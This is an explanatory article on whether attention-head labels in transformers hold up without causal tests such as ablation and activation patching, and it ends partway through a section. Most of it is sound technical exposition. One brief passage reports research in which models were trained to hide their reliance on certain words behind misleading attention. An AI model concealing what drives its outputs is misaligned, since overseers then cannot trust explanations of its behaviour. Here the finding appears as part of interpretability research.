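# Whether to Believe an Attention Head's Label Without a Causal Test

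## What an attention head does and how heads get their names

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It gathers information from earlier positions in a text and adds the result to the model's representation of the current position. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 144 heads, and Llama 2 7B has 1,024. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations a trained network performs, have named some of these heads after what they seem to do, such as "induction head", "name-mover head" and "retrieval head". A name like this, or head label, is a claim about the head's function. Calling head 7 "the lookup head", for example, means claiming that the model uses head 7 to look things up. The evidence is often a picture of which tokens head 7 attends to, and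 readers need to know what a head computes to judge how well such a picture supports the claim.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2). It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads that work in parallel, followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at each position into a score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry as the next token.

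Every head and every MLP reads the running vector and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but carries information between layers. The final vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the components have added, so it makes sense to speak of one head's contribution. However, later components compute their outputs from what earlier ones have added, so removing one head can change what many others do.

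### Inside one head

Write $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$. A head has four matrices of learned weights, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. At the current position $i$ it computes a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$, and at every position it can read from it computes a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$. The dot product of a query and a key is a match score. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, which yields positive weights that sum to one:

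$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l)}$$

(Most models first divide the scores by a constant to keep them in a workable range.) Match scores of 3, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so a position with a modestly higher score gets most of the attention. Each $a_{ij}$ is called an attention weight, and the full table of weights is the head's attention pattern. In GPT-type models, $j$ runs over only the current and earlier positions.

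So far the head has settled where to read and has moved nothing. For the moving it computes a value vector at each position, $v_j = W_V x_j$, averages the values using the attention weights, and passes the average through the output matrix:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_j a_{ij} v_j = \sum_j a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The model adds $h_i$ to the residual stream at position $i$.

In the right-hand form, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ appear only inside the attention weights, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ appear outside them. Elhage and colleagues call the part that sets the weights the QK circuit and the part that sets what the head writes the OV circuit. We can study the two separately by saving every attention pattern from one run of the model and freezing those patterns in a second run, which makes what each head writes a linear function of the vectors it reads. An attention pattern shows the result of the QK circuit but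 not what the OV circuit does.

Two kinds of experiment intervene on a head instead of just observing it. Ablation removes the head's contribution by setting it to zero or to a stand-in such as its average, then measures what changes. Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run of the model with the value from another run, usually on a different prompt. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace the field's move from attention pictures to such interventions, and they keep the pictures as a source of hypotheses.

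### Where the labels came from

The oldest labels, such as *previous-token head*, describe only where a head attends. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through BERT, a Google model that reads text in both directions, and found four heads that on average put more than half their attention on the previous token. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), a study of translation models, Voita, Talbot and colleagues called a head positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time.

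*Syntactic heads* also got their name from attention patterns. Clark and colleagues treated each head as a parser that needs no training. For each word, they took the other word that received the most attention as the head's answer, and they scored the answers against sentences that linguists had annotated. One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for always guessing a word at the best fixed distance. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head scored 70.4% and the fixed guess 70.2%, so calling that head syntactic would name it for something that word order already gives. Voita and colleagues built the comparison into their definition and required a head to beat the fixed guess by at least 10%. They also found that when they trained the model to do without as many heads as it could, the positional and syntactic heads were the last to be removed.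 This is evidence that those heads were important, but it leaves open whether they were important for their syntax.

The name *induction head* is based on both weights and attention patterns. Elhage and colleagues took a two-layer transformer without MLPs and calculated, from the weights alone, how strongly each second-layer head reads the output of each first-layer head. A few second-layer heads read strongly from a single first-layer head, which was a previous-token head. Their attention patterns suggested that when the current token has occurred before, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and copies that token. If a text contains A B and later A, the head predicts B. It can do this because the previous-token head writes information about the preceding token into each position. The induction head looks for positions where that information matches the current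 token, and these are the positions just after the earlier occurrences. Elhage and colleagues checked this account on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help, and again in the weights, which showed both the matching and the copying.

With *name-mover heads* the order was reversed, and an intervention came first. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They used path patching, a form of activation patching that confines the change to chosen routes through the model, and found three heads whose direct effect on the output strongly favoured the right name. They then found that these heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the right name, which suggested the label. To test it, they fed names through each head's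 OV circuit. The same name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The same search found two heads that attend to names in the same way but lower the logit of the attended name. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers. One of them, L10H7 (head 7 of layer 10, counting from zero), later got a broader name. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, ablated it on ordinary web text and sampled the predictions that worsened most. In 80% of them, the head had been suppressing a word from the context that earlier layers were predicting. The label *copy-suppression head* therefore came from ablation, and McDougall and colleagues then supported it with an analysis of the weights. The change of name also shows how much a label can depend on the prompts on which the head was first noticed.

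*Retrieval heads* are again identified by where they attend. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text and asked a question that the model could answer only by copying the needle. A head scores a hit when its most-attended token lies in the needle and is the same token that the model is generating. The retrieval score is the fraction of the needle's tokens that the head hits, averaged over about 600 trials, and heads that score above 0.1 are called retrieval heads. The score uses the model's output but not the head's own, so a head can score a hit on a token that another head caused the model to generate. Wu and colleagues then masked the heads they had selected this way.

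### The induction score

Most papers that report induction heads today identify them with a single number, which derives from a stricter definition. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) required two properties on repeated random tokens. The first is prefix matching, meaning that the head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token. The second is copying, meaning that the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. The paper measured prefix matching from the attention pattern and copying from the head's output.

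The induction score keeps the first. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, give it in full. Take $N$ tokens, show them to the model twice in a row, and compute

$$\text{induction score} = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j=2}^{N} a_{N+j-1,\,j}$$

Here $j$ is a position in the first copy, and $N+j-1$ is the position in the second copy where the token from position $j-1$ repeats.

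For the sequence A B C D E A B C D E, $N$ is 5. The second B is at position 7, and the sum includes its attention weight on position 3, the first C. The score averages these weights over the repeated half, so it ranges from 0 for a head that never attends to the token after the earlier copy to 1 for a head that attends only to that token. Bajaj and colleagues use 1,000 common tokens on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use 50 random tokens and average over 1,000 sequences.

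The induction score is calculated only from attention weights, so it would stay the same if a head's $W_O$ were set to zero and the head wrote nothing. Inferring copying from a high score has some support, since Olsson and colleagues found that heads with high prefix-matching scores also tend to have positive copying scores. But a tendency across many heads doesn't establish that a particular head copies, and neither property shows that the model relies on the head. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablates the five heads with the most induction-like attention in each of several models. This removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the improvement that the model gets from seeing a block of tokens a second time, depending on the model.

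The score can also miss heads. The Transformer Circuits Thread article on HeadVis, a tool for browsing attention heads, reports heads in the middle layers that match on something looser than the identical token, and the score does not track these. Part of the trouble is that "induction head" has two definitions. *Some common confusion about induction heads* distinguishes a behavioural definition from a mechanistic one, which refers to the two-head arrangement that Elhage and colleagues worked out, and points out that a head can satisfy the behavioural definition through some other arrangement.

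Software has made it easy to label heads from their attention patterns. TransformerLens, an open-source interpretability library, has a `transformer_lens.head_detector` module that compares a head's attention pattern with a template. It comes with three ready-made templates, named previous-token head, duplicate-token head and induction head.

### Labels in later work

*Attention Head Labels*, a short catalogue, describes the names as "hypotheses about computations" and separates labels for a pattern from labels for a mechanism. Later papers often drop the distinction. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks the heads of GPT-2 small by a new measure of their attention and uses "heads with known functions" to interpret the ranking. Three of these are labelled induction heads because they have high induction scores,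 and the name movers are taken from Wang and colleagues. The name movers are among the best-tested heads in the literature, but even their label describes only part of what they do. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024), which classifies heads from their weights, confirms that all three name movers copy names and finds that each also implements many other relations, so a result about them on general text may have little to do with names.

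A label's definition can also change between papers. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) say they follow Wu and colleagues' definition of a retrieval head, but they set the threshold at 0.01, a tenth of the original. In Qwen2.5-7B, 203 of 784 heads then qualify in at least one of five languages, and 117 of them, 15% of all heads, qualify in all five. Wu and colleagues had found 3% to 6% in the models they studied. Patel and colleagues run masking experiments only on the 25 highest-scoring heads for each language, so they label the rest from attention alone. They also cite work that uses retrieval heads to decide how to compress a model's stored context head by head. In such a system, mislabelling a head can make the model discard information it needs.

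## Splitting the label into claims that can be tested

Take the prompt "Ana has the red bike. Ben has the blue bike. Ben's bike is". A model can answer "blue" by finding Ben's entry and copying the colour. Suppose someone says that head 7 is the lookup head for prompts like this. That sentence contains five claims, and a head can satisfy some of them without the others:

1. Reading: when the model has to answer, head 7 attends to the looked-up item, here the token "blue".
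2. Writing: head 7 adds that item's content to the residual stream.
3. Dependence: the model's answer depends on what head 7 wrote.
4. Job: head 7 contributes by looking the item up, and not by supporting the output in some general way.
5. Scope: all this holds on ordinary inputs as well as on the prompts that someone built to study it.

### What would count against each claim

A low attention weight on "blue" counts against the reading claim. So does a high weight that stays the same when the question changes. If we ask about Ana instead, the attention should move to "red". If it stays on "blue", the head may be attending to the most recent colour. A set of prompts in which the last colour is always the answer would hide this.

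To test the writing claim, we can swap "blue" for "green" and check whether the head's output changes to match. If it doesn't, the claim fails, even if the head attends to the colour word exactly as the label predicts. By the middle layers, the vector at "blue" also holds whatever earlier components have added there, such as the owner's name, so a head can attend to "blue" and copy something other than the colour. A head can also lower the logit of the word it attends to, as the negative name movers do with names. But a head that doesn't directly raise the logit of "blue" may still write the colour in a form that later components convert.

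If a simple classifier can read the colour from the head's output, that supports the writing claim but does not establish dependence. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish the information a component represents from the information later computations use. Dependence concerns use, so it is in doubt if we replace head 7's output and the log-probability of "blue" (the natural logarithm of its probability, measured in nats) does not change.

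A head's attention can make the head look more or less important to the model's output than it is. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) examines heads involved in sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers expected two heads to serve particular types of sycophancy, but setting either to zero barely changed the model's output (a KL divergence below 0.00025). Another head, L30H7, looked unremarkable on all six of their attention metrics, and they found its effect only through ablation.

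The job claim is doubtful if removing head 7 harms unrelated tasks as much as it harms lookup. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, selected the five heads of GPT-2 small with the largest effects on a word-copying task. On fresh prompts, zeroing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 for a random head. After Huang subtracted the damage to an arithmetic task, the remaining effect was not clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger rerun). The heads matter for copying, but the experiment doesn't establish that copying is their job.

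The claim about scope can be false in two ways. The model may handle most ordinary lookups without head 7, or head 7 may mostly do something else. The name movers have the second problem, since their weights also implement relations unrelated to names.

### Identity and role

Mechanistic Validity, a website that sets out criteria for judging claims about model components, distinguishes a component's identity from its role. Its example, in *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, is head 9.9 of GPT-2 small, one of the name movers. "Head 9.9 is in the IOI circuit" is a claim about identity, that the head is one of the components that perform indirect object identification (IOI), the Mary-and-John task. "Head 9.9 is a name-mover" is a claim about role, or what the head does in that circuit. The site calls moving from identity to role "the single most common silent overclaim" in the field.

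Ablation measures how large a head's effect is, but not how the head produces it. Suppose that removing head 7 makes "blue" much less likely. Head 7 may have copied "blue", as its label claims. It may instead have raised the logits of all colours while another head chose among them, marked Ben's entry so that a later head could find it, or supplied a constant that later layers need to work normally. Any of these would explain the drop, so the ablation alone doesn't show that the label is correct.

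A more careful measurement can rule out some of these accounts. If head 7 copied "blue", removing the head should shrink the gap between the logits of "blue" and "red". If it raised the logits of all colours equally, the gap should stay roughly the same. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation the head supposedly performs, then working out which later quantities should change and which should not. Ablation can therefore help test a head's role, provided that the rival accounts predict different results.

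Removing heads can damage mainly one kind of task without showing what those heads do. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, zeroed five heads in the language model Qwen2.5-7B. The correct answers to clock-arithmetic questions lost 1.875 nats, and no other family of prompts lost more than 0.486. Quirke then tested whether the most important of the five heads selects the arithmetic operation by moving its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This made the addition prompt's answer 1.209 nats more likely, but a source prompt that required the same operation as the target had a slightly larger effect, 1.338 nats. Quirke concludes that the head was carrying broad context from the prompt, not the operation.

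Mechanistic Validity's *Interpretive Validity* matches the wording of a claim to the evidence for it. With ablation alone, we can say that the head is causally necessary for the task. If its OV weights also have the right structure, we can say that it implements a copying operation. To say that it carries out the name-moving step of an algorithm, we also need to swap internal values between prompts and check the results against an explicit model of that algorithm.

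Sources differ on how much ablation proves, even about identity. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* requires only causal evidence for an identity claim, meaning that ablating the component changes the output. Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens* is stricter. Cutting a factory's power line stops production, but the power line isn't part of any particular manufacturing process. Some components of a model are similar, because every computation passes through them. The stricter standard is more useful because the looser one would include such components in every mechanism.

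An ablation can also do damage by disrupting the rest of the system. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing one brain region disrupted singing at once, while permanently damaging it caused only a deficit from which the birds recovered. The sudden silencing had disturbed downstream circuits. A trained model has no time to recover from an ablation, so its immediate failure may overstate how much it depends on the head.

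### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies them to interpretability. Association questions are about what we can learn by watching the model, such as whether head 7's output correlates with the answer "blue". Intervention questions are about what happens when we change something, such as how much less likely the correct answers become if we zero head 7 across a set of prompts. Counterfactual questions are about a single run. For example, if the model answered "blue" to this prompt, would it still have done so if head 7 had written nothing?

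Write $h$ for the head's output, $y$ for the model's answer and $x_0$ for one particular prompt. A positive finding at each level then has the form

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{association:}\quad & p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)\\
\text{intervention:}\quad & p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h)) \neq p(y)\\
\text{counterfactual:}\quad & y_{h \leftarrow \tilde h}(x_0) \neq y(x_0)
\end{aligned}
$$

where $do(h := \tilde h)$ means that the experimenter sets the head's output to $\tilde h$ instead of letting the model compute it.

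Evidence from one level does not support a claim at a higher one. For example, an earlier component might identify the relevant entry and pass the result both to head 7 and to the heads that produce the answer. Head 7's output would then predict the answer without contributing to it. An intervention would expose this, but interventions also have limits. Joshi and colleagues describe patching a head on the Mary-and-John task with its activation from a prompt in which the names are swapped. If the answer changes, we know that this intervention on this head affects the behaviour under the tested conditions, but not that the head is the mechanism, since other routes may exist.

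The five claims fall on the levels as follows.

| Claim | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Association | Recorded attention weights are enough. Checking that the attention follows the question also takes an intervention on the prompt. |
| Writing | Association or intervention | We can record the head's output, or change the item and see whether the output follows. |
| Dependence | Intervention or counterfactual | An average effect over many prompts is interventional. "This answer came from head 7" is counterfactual. |
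| Job | Counterfactual | "Head 7 performs the lookup" excludes other explanations of the same effect, so one ablation result can't settle it. |
| Scope | Same as the claim being extended | The question is whether a result from one set of inputs carries over to another. |

By this scheme, someone who sees an attention pattern and writes that the head "performs" lookup has made a claim two levels above what the evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues had a language model compare wording with method for 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. In 53.5% of the claims it could score, the wording could suggest a higher level than the method supported, and in 12.4% the gap was two levels. These figures depend heavily on the annotator. When seven models classified the same claims under a fixed prompt, the share with a gap ranged from 34% to 66%. The paper also classifies "encodes" inconsistently,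 as a counterfactual word in the annotation guide but under association in the checklist at the end.

It is also debatable how hard the counterfactual level is to reach. A transformer computes the same probabilities each time it runs the same prompt, so we can rerun the prompt with head 7 zeroed and see what would have happened. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes counterfactuals as easy to obtain in neural networks for this kind of reason. The 2026 paper, which Mueller co-wrote, treats them as harder to obtain, because patching changes an activation but a counterfactual also requires a model of what should stay fixed.

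Both positions are partly right. The rerun shows what the output would have been with zeros in place of head 7's contribution, but not whether this change fairly represents head 7 not looking up the colour, which is what the label is about. We also have to decide whether to recompute the later heads' outputs after the change or keep the original ones, and the two choices can give different answers.

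### A head that attends to the right item while the answer comes from elsewhere

Suppose that head 7 puts nearly all its attention on the correct colour in every prompt, however we rearrange the list, but the model computes the answer by another route and makes no use of head 7. The reading claim, which is the one an attention picture displays, is the only claim that is certainly true. The writing claim may or may not be true, because head 7 could write nothing about the colour or write it in a direction that no later component uses. The dependence claim is false. The job claim is false too, because head 7 can't be how the model looks up an answer that it gets from somewhere else. The scope claim is also false, although the attention may well look the same on ordinary text.

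Real models contain heads that come close to this. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) tests language models on patterns such as AAABAAA, where the correct continuation is B. Some heads, which the paper calls novelty heads, attend to the distinctive elements that people also look at. In this pattern, that element is B, the correct answer. Yet removing the novelty heads did less damage, on average, than removing random heads. This is an average over the group, so individual novelty heads may still matter.

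*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared individual heads in a transformer that predicts values in tables. On a task that involved multiplying two numbers and adding a third, two heads in the first layer had equally concentrated attention. Ablating one had the largest effect of any head in the model, while ablating the other had almost none. The match with head 7 is only partial, because the study measured how concentrated the attention was, not whether it fell on the right item.

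If ablating a head changes nothing, the head may be idle like head 7, or it may be redundant. Mueller illustrates redundancy with two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have broken the bottle alone, so removing one makes no difference, but it would be odd to conclude that neither rock broke it. Similarly, suppose the model is choosing between "blue" and "red", whose logits are equal except that two heads each add 6 to the logit of "blue". With both heads, the probability of "blue" is $1/(1+e^{-12})$, or about 0.99999. Without one of them it is still 0.998, and without both it is 0.5. Someone who ablated the heads one at a time and looked only at the probability would wrongly conclude that both were idle.

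We can separate an idle head from a redundant one by removing the other route first and then ablating the head. Ablation now has an effect if the head is redundant, but still has none if it is idle. A redundant head may satisfy the reading, writing and job claims, which would make it *a* lookup head but not *the* lookup head. In a third case, which Mueller calls preemption, a head contributes only after another is removed. Such a head can do the lookup, but the intact model doesn't rely on it.

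When Mueller wrote in 2024, researchers had already found backup heads of this kind, but no one had yet shown simultaneous redundancy, as with the two rocks, in a large language model. Mueller expected components to add to each other's effects more often, so that each could be detected by itself. Whether an effect is detectable depends on the measure. In the two-head example, ablating one head cuts the logit gap from 12 to 6 but barely changes the probability.

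## What an attention pattern can and cannot show

A head's output is a sum with one term per position, and we can look at a single term on its own. What moves from position $j$ to position $i$ through the head is

$$c_{ij} = a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The contribution is the attention weight $a_{ij}$ times the transformed value vector. The vector's direction determines which logits and later components the contribution can affect, and its length affects the size of the contribution as much as the weight does. An attention pattern shows the weights but not the vectors.

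### A three-position example

Take the prompt about Ana's red bike and Ben's blue one again, and suppose head 7 raises the logit of "blue" relative to "red". The unembedding matrix has a direction for each word. If $u$ is the "blue" direction minus the "red" direction, the dot product $u \cdot W_O W_V x_j$ is the amount that position $j$ adds to the gap between the two logits per unit of attention weight. (This leaves aside the normalisation step before the unembedding, which rescales the vector.) Multiplying by the weight gives the position's contribution. Here are invented numbers for three positions, with the weights on all the others too small to matter:

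| Token | Attention weight | Write toward "blue" per unit of weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ana" | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| "blue" | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| "is" | 0.10 | 0.0 | 0 |

The total is 0.67, which nearly doubles the odds of "blue" against "red". The token "blue" supplies 90% of that total with 20% of the attention, while "Ana" supplies 10% with 70%. Someone who labeled this head from its attention pattern would call it a head that attends to the first word and miss the lookup. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If the head put 0.70 of its attention on "blue" but wrote only 0.1 per unit of weight there, the pattern would look like a lookup even though that position added only 0.07 to the total.

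Researchers can also compute such projections for whole heads. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) studied a classifier that detects prompt injection, meaning text written to hijack a language model. They projected each head's output onto the difference between the "injection" and "benign" directions, then multiplied the result by measures of how much the head and its layer add to the residual stream. Ablating the six heads that scored highest on correctly detected attacks made the classifier miss 257 more attacks out of roughly 10,000. Ablating six heads chosen by the projection alone made it miss 161 more. These effects are modest. A known weakness of the projection is that it treats a vector from a middle layer as if it were already in the form that the final layer uses.

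### What follows from a low weight and from a high one

If the attention weight $a_{ij}$ is zero, $c_{ij}$ is zero whatever the vector is, so nothing moves directly from $j$ to $i$ through that head. But a high weight doesn't establish that the relevant content moved, because the contribution may still be tiny, point away from the answer, or carry other content.

In practice the zero is only approximate, because softmax gives a positive weight to every position the head can read. A position's contribution is at most its weight times the length of its vector, so a position with a small weight can still contribute a lot if its vector is long. In the table's units, a position with a weight of 0.02 that writes 30 per unit of weight adds 0.60, as much as "blue" did.

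Even an attention weight of exactly zero rules out only head 7 moving the colour directly from "blue" to the final position. Another head may still move it there. Head 7 may attend to "blue" from some other position and move the colour to that position. Or an earlier head may have copied the colour to a token that head 7 does attend to.

### A toy model that looks things up without showing it

*Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow*, a blog post of June 2026, warns readers not to believe a sentence like "head 7 is the lookup head" without a causal test. The post examines a small transformer whose only task is described in a companion post, *Attention Is a Learned Pointer Dereference*. The model receives a string of memory bits followed by an address, and it has to output the bit stored at that address. If the memory is 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 and the address is 101 (binary for 5), the answer is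 0, the bit in cell 5, counting from zero.

One attention layer isn't enough to find the addressed cell, because a first-layer head forms its query at the final position before that position has received information from the others. The query therefore depends only on the final token. In the example, that token is the last address bit, 1, so the query would be the same for 001, 011, 101 and 111, and the head cannot single out cell 5. With two layers, the first can gather the address bits at one position, and the second can use the full address to find the cell. The trained two-layer model's attention shows this arrangement, since at the output position, the relevant head puts almost all its weight on the addressed cell.

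In such a small model, attention patterns can support a head's label by elimination. If changing the addressed bit changes the answer, the bit's value must reach the output position, and only attention heads move information between positions. If only one head carries a non-negligible contribution from the addressed cell to the output position, and no other position has picked up the bit earlier, the value must have come through that head. This argument requires the patterns of all the heads, an intervention on the input and a check on the vectors, so one head's pattern is not enough.

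With a larger memory, the two-layer model no longer solved the task and scored slightly above chance. Making it wider or training it longer didn't help. A three-layer model with the same width and training budget did solve the task, but its attention no longer showed the lookup. For most addresses, the final query's attention was barely concentrated on the correct cell.

The author then tested the deeper model without looking inside it. Flipping the bit in the addressed cell made the output match the new value about 99.5% of the time, while flipping a bit in any other cell changed the output about 0.5% of the time. This is strong evidence that the model as a whole retrieves the right bit, but it doesn't show which components do so, because the flip changes the input and any component can respond to it.

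To find out where the bit travels, the author used activation patching on two runs that differed only in the addressed bit. The author copied the residual stream from the original run into the run with the flipped bit, one layer and one position at a time, and recorded where this restored the original answer. The results traced the bit's value across the layers from the addressed cell toward the output position, a route the attention maps had not shown.

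The author first expected a particular layer to refine a lookup that earlier layers had begun, and then expected each head to handle a share of the addresses. According to the post, the data refuted both ideas, and the details are in a book chapter. The author was left with a less specific account, in which the extra depth helps to assemble the query in stages and the lookup is spread across the model.

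As the post describes them, these tests locate layers and positions, not heads. Restoring the residual stream at one position can show that the bit's value has arrived by a certain layer, and so that at least one head carried it, but not which one. Identifying the head would require patching or ablating each head's output separately. The post therefore gives a good reason to doubt a label based on attention, but it neither confirms nor refutes a label for any single head. It also doesn't establish why the deeper model's attention is so hard to read. The post's explanation is that the value vectors can suppress a heavily attended cell or carry information from a lightly attended one, and that the work is spread over several heads and layers. Measuring $c_{ij}$ for each head would show how much each of these matters.

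### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

Before most of the work on naming transformer heads, researchers argued about the related question of whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that this debate mostly concerned BiLSTM text classifiers, which are simpler than transformers. A BiLSTM reads a text in both directions and produces a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. A single attention mechanism averages the hidden states, and a final layer turns the average into a class, such as "positive review".

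Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They tested this against the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word's input, and against the change in the output when they left the word out. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDb film reviews, attention had an average tau of 0.37 with the gradient and about 0.30 with leaving words out. On a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts, its average tau with the gradient was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other.

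In their second experiment, Jain and Wallace held the hidden states fixed and changed the attention weights. They shuffled the weights at random 100 times for each text, and also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output within 0.01. In one negative review, the original attention fell heavily on "waste". An alternative set of weights moved the emphasis to "was" and left the prediction at 0.01, and shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. They found such alternatives for many texts. One exception was recognising diabetes from hospital notes. When the model predicted diabetes, changing the weights did change the output, probably because a few telling words decide those cases.

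The formula for a weighted average suggests why shuffling can do so little. If every hidden state were the same vector $v$, the average would be

$$\sum_j a_j v = v$$

for any weights that sum to one. Real hidden states aren't identical, but a BiLSTM lets each word influence the states of all the others, so many states may carry the same evidence. Jain and Wallace suspected this kind of mixing. When they replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the average tau between attention and gradient on the film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. A weight on a hidden state is therefore not the same thing as a weight on the word at that position, and the same caution applies to transformers.

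In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested the weaker claim that attention ranks the vectors entering the attention layer by their importance to the decision. They set weights in the final attention layer to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and ran the classifier again. Zeroing the highest weight usually changed the output more than zeroing a random one, so the weights were informative. But in models that attended to whole sentences, the predicted class stayed the same whichever weight was zeroed in 84% to 90% of test cases, depending on the dataset. One likely reason is that several sentences in a document can each be enough to classify it.

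Serrano and Smith then removed items from the top of a ranking downward until the predicted class changed. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. In every model with an encoder that mixed information between words, the gradient ranking beat the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as it lost. In models without such an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. They concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance, a more moderate finding than the title of Jain and Wallace's paper suggests.

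Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepting the weak correlations but objecting to the experiment with alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, independently of the part of the model that computes them. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, and the model reduces their weighted average to a single prediction, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result. Finding another set that works doesn't show that the model didn't use its own. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) similarly objected that nobody would rely on weights that the model never produces.

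Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. In the first, they fixed all the attention weights to be equal and retrained the model. On two news datasets, this barely lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy on which 1 is perfect. On one of them, it fell from 0.964 to 0.960. Because the models did almost as well without learned weights, these datasets can't settle whether attention explains anything. In the second test, they trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary from that alone. On the diabetes task, the weights varied a good deal for texts without the diagnosis, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found there less surprising.

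For a third test, they took the weights from a trained BiLSTM and used them in a simpler model that looks at each word without its context. If the weights were arbitrary, they should be of little use there. The fourth test trained an adversary, a complete model that imitates the original's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. The adversary's weights then went through the same simple model. The F1 scores were:

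| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews (SST) | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were useful outside the model that produced them, so they held information about which words matter. The adversarial models' weights were much worse, except on the anaemia task. Yet these models classified about as well as the originals with clearly different attention, although the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. Pruthi and colleagues likewise trained models to give little attention to certain words while still relying on them, which concealed that reliance.

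Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what the explanation is for. Attention can provide a plausible explanation, which is one that people find sensible. A faithful explanation has to match how the model actually reached its output, and their own adversarial models gave a reason to doubt that attention does this. The title "not not explanation" is accurate because the reply weakened an argument against attention without establishing that attention is faithful. The dispute therefore supports using a head's attention pattern as a lead when naming the head, but a pattern that makes sense to a person shows only that the name is plausible.

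A more recent experiment, reported in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026), changed attention in transformers that generate text by adding a bonus to the match scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head. The strongest bonus raised the attention on these tokens by 16% to 24%. Prediction should have improved if more attention meant more useful information, but it did not change in GPT-2 or a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model and may have worsened in a 3-billion-parameter one. In OPT-1.3B, gains and losses roughly cancelled. The LLaMA results rest on two random seeds each, and the researchers confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens but reported the lack of benefit at 40 to 90. Since they changed all the heads at once, helpful and harmful effects could also have offset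 each other.

### Measuring the vectors as well as the weights

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed a direct repair. Instead of the attention weight, they measured the length of the whole contribution,

$$\lVert a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j \rVert$$

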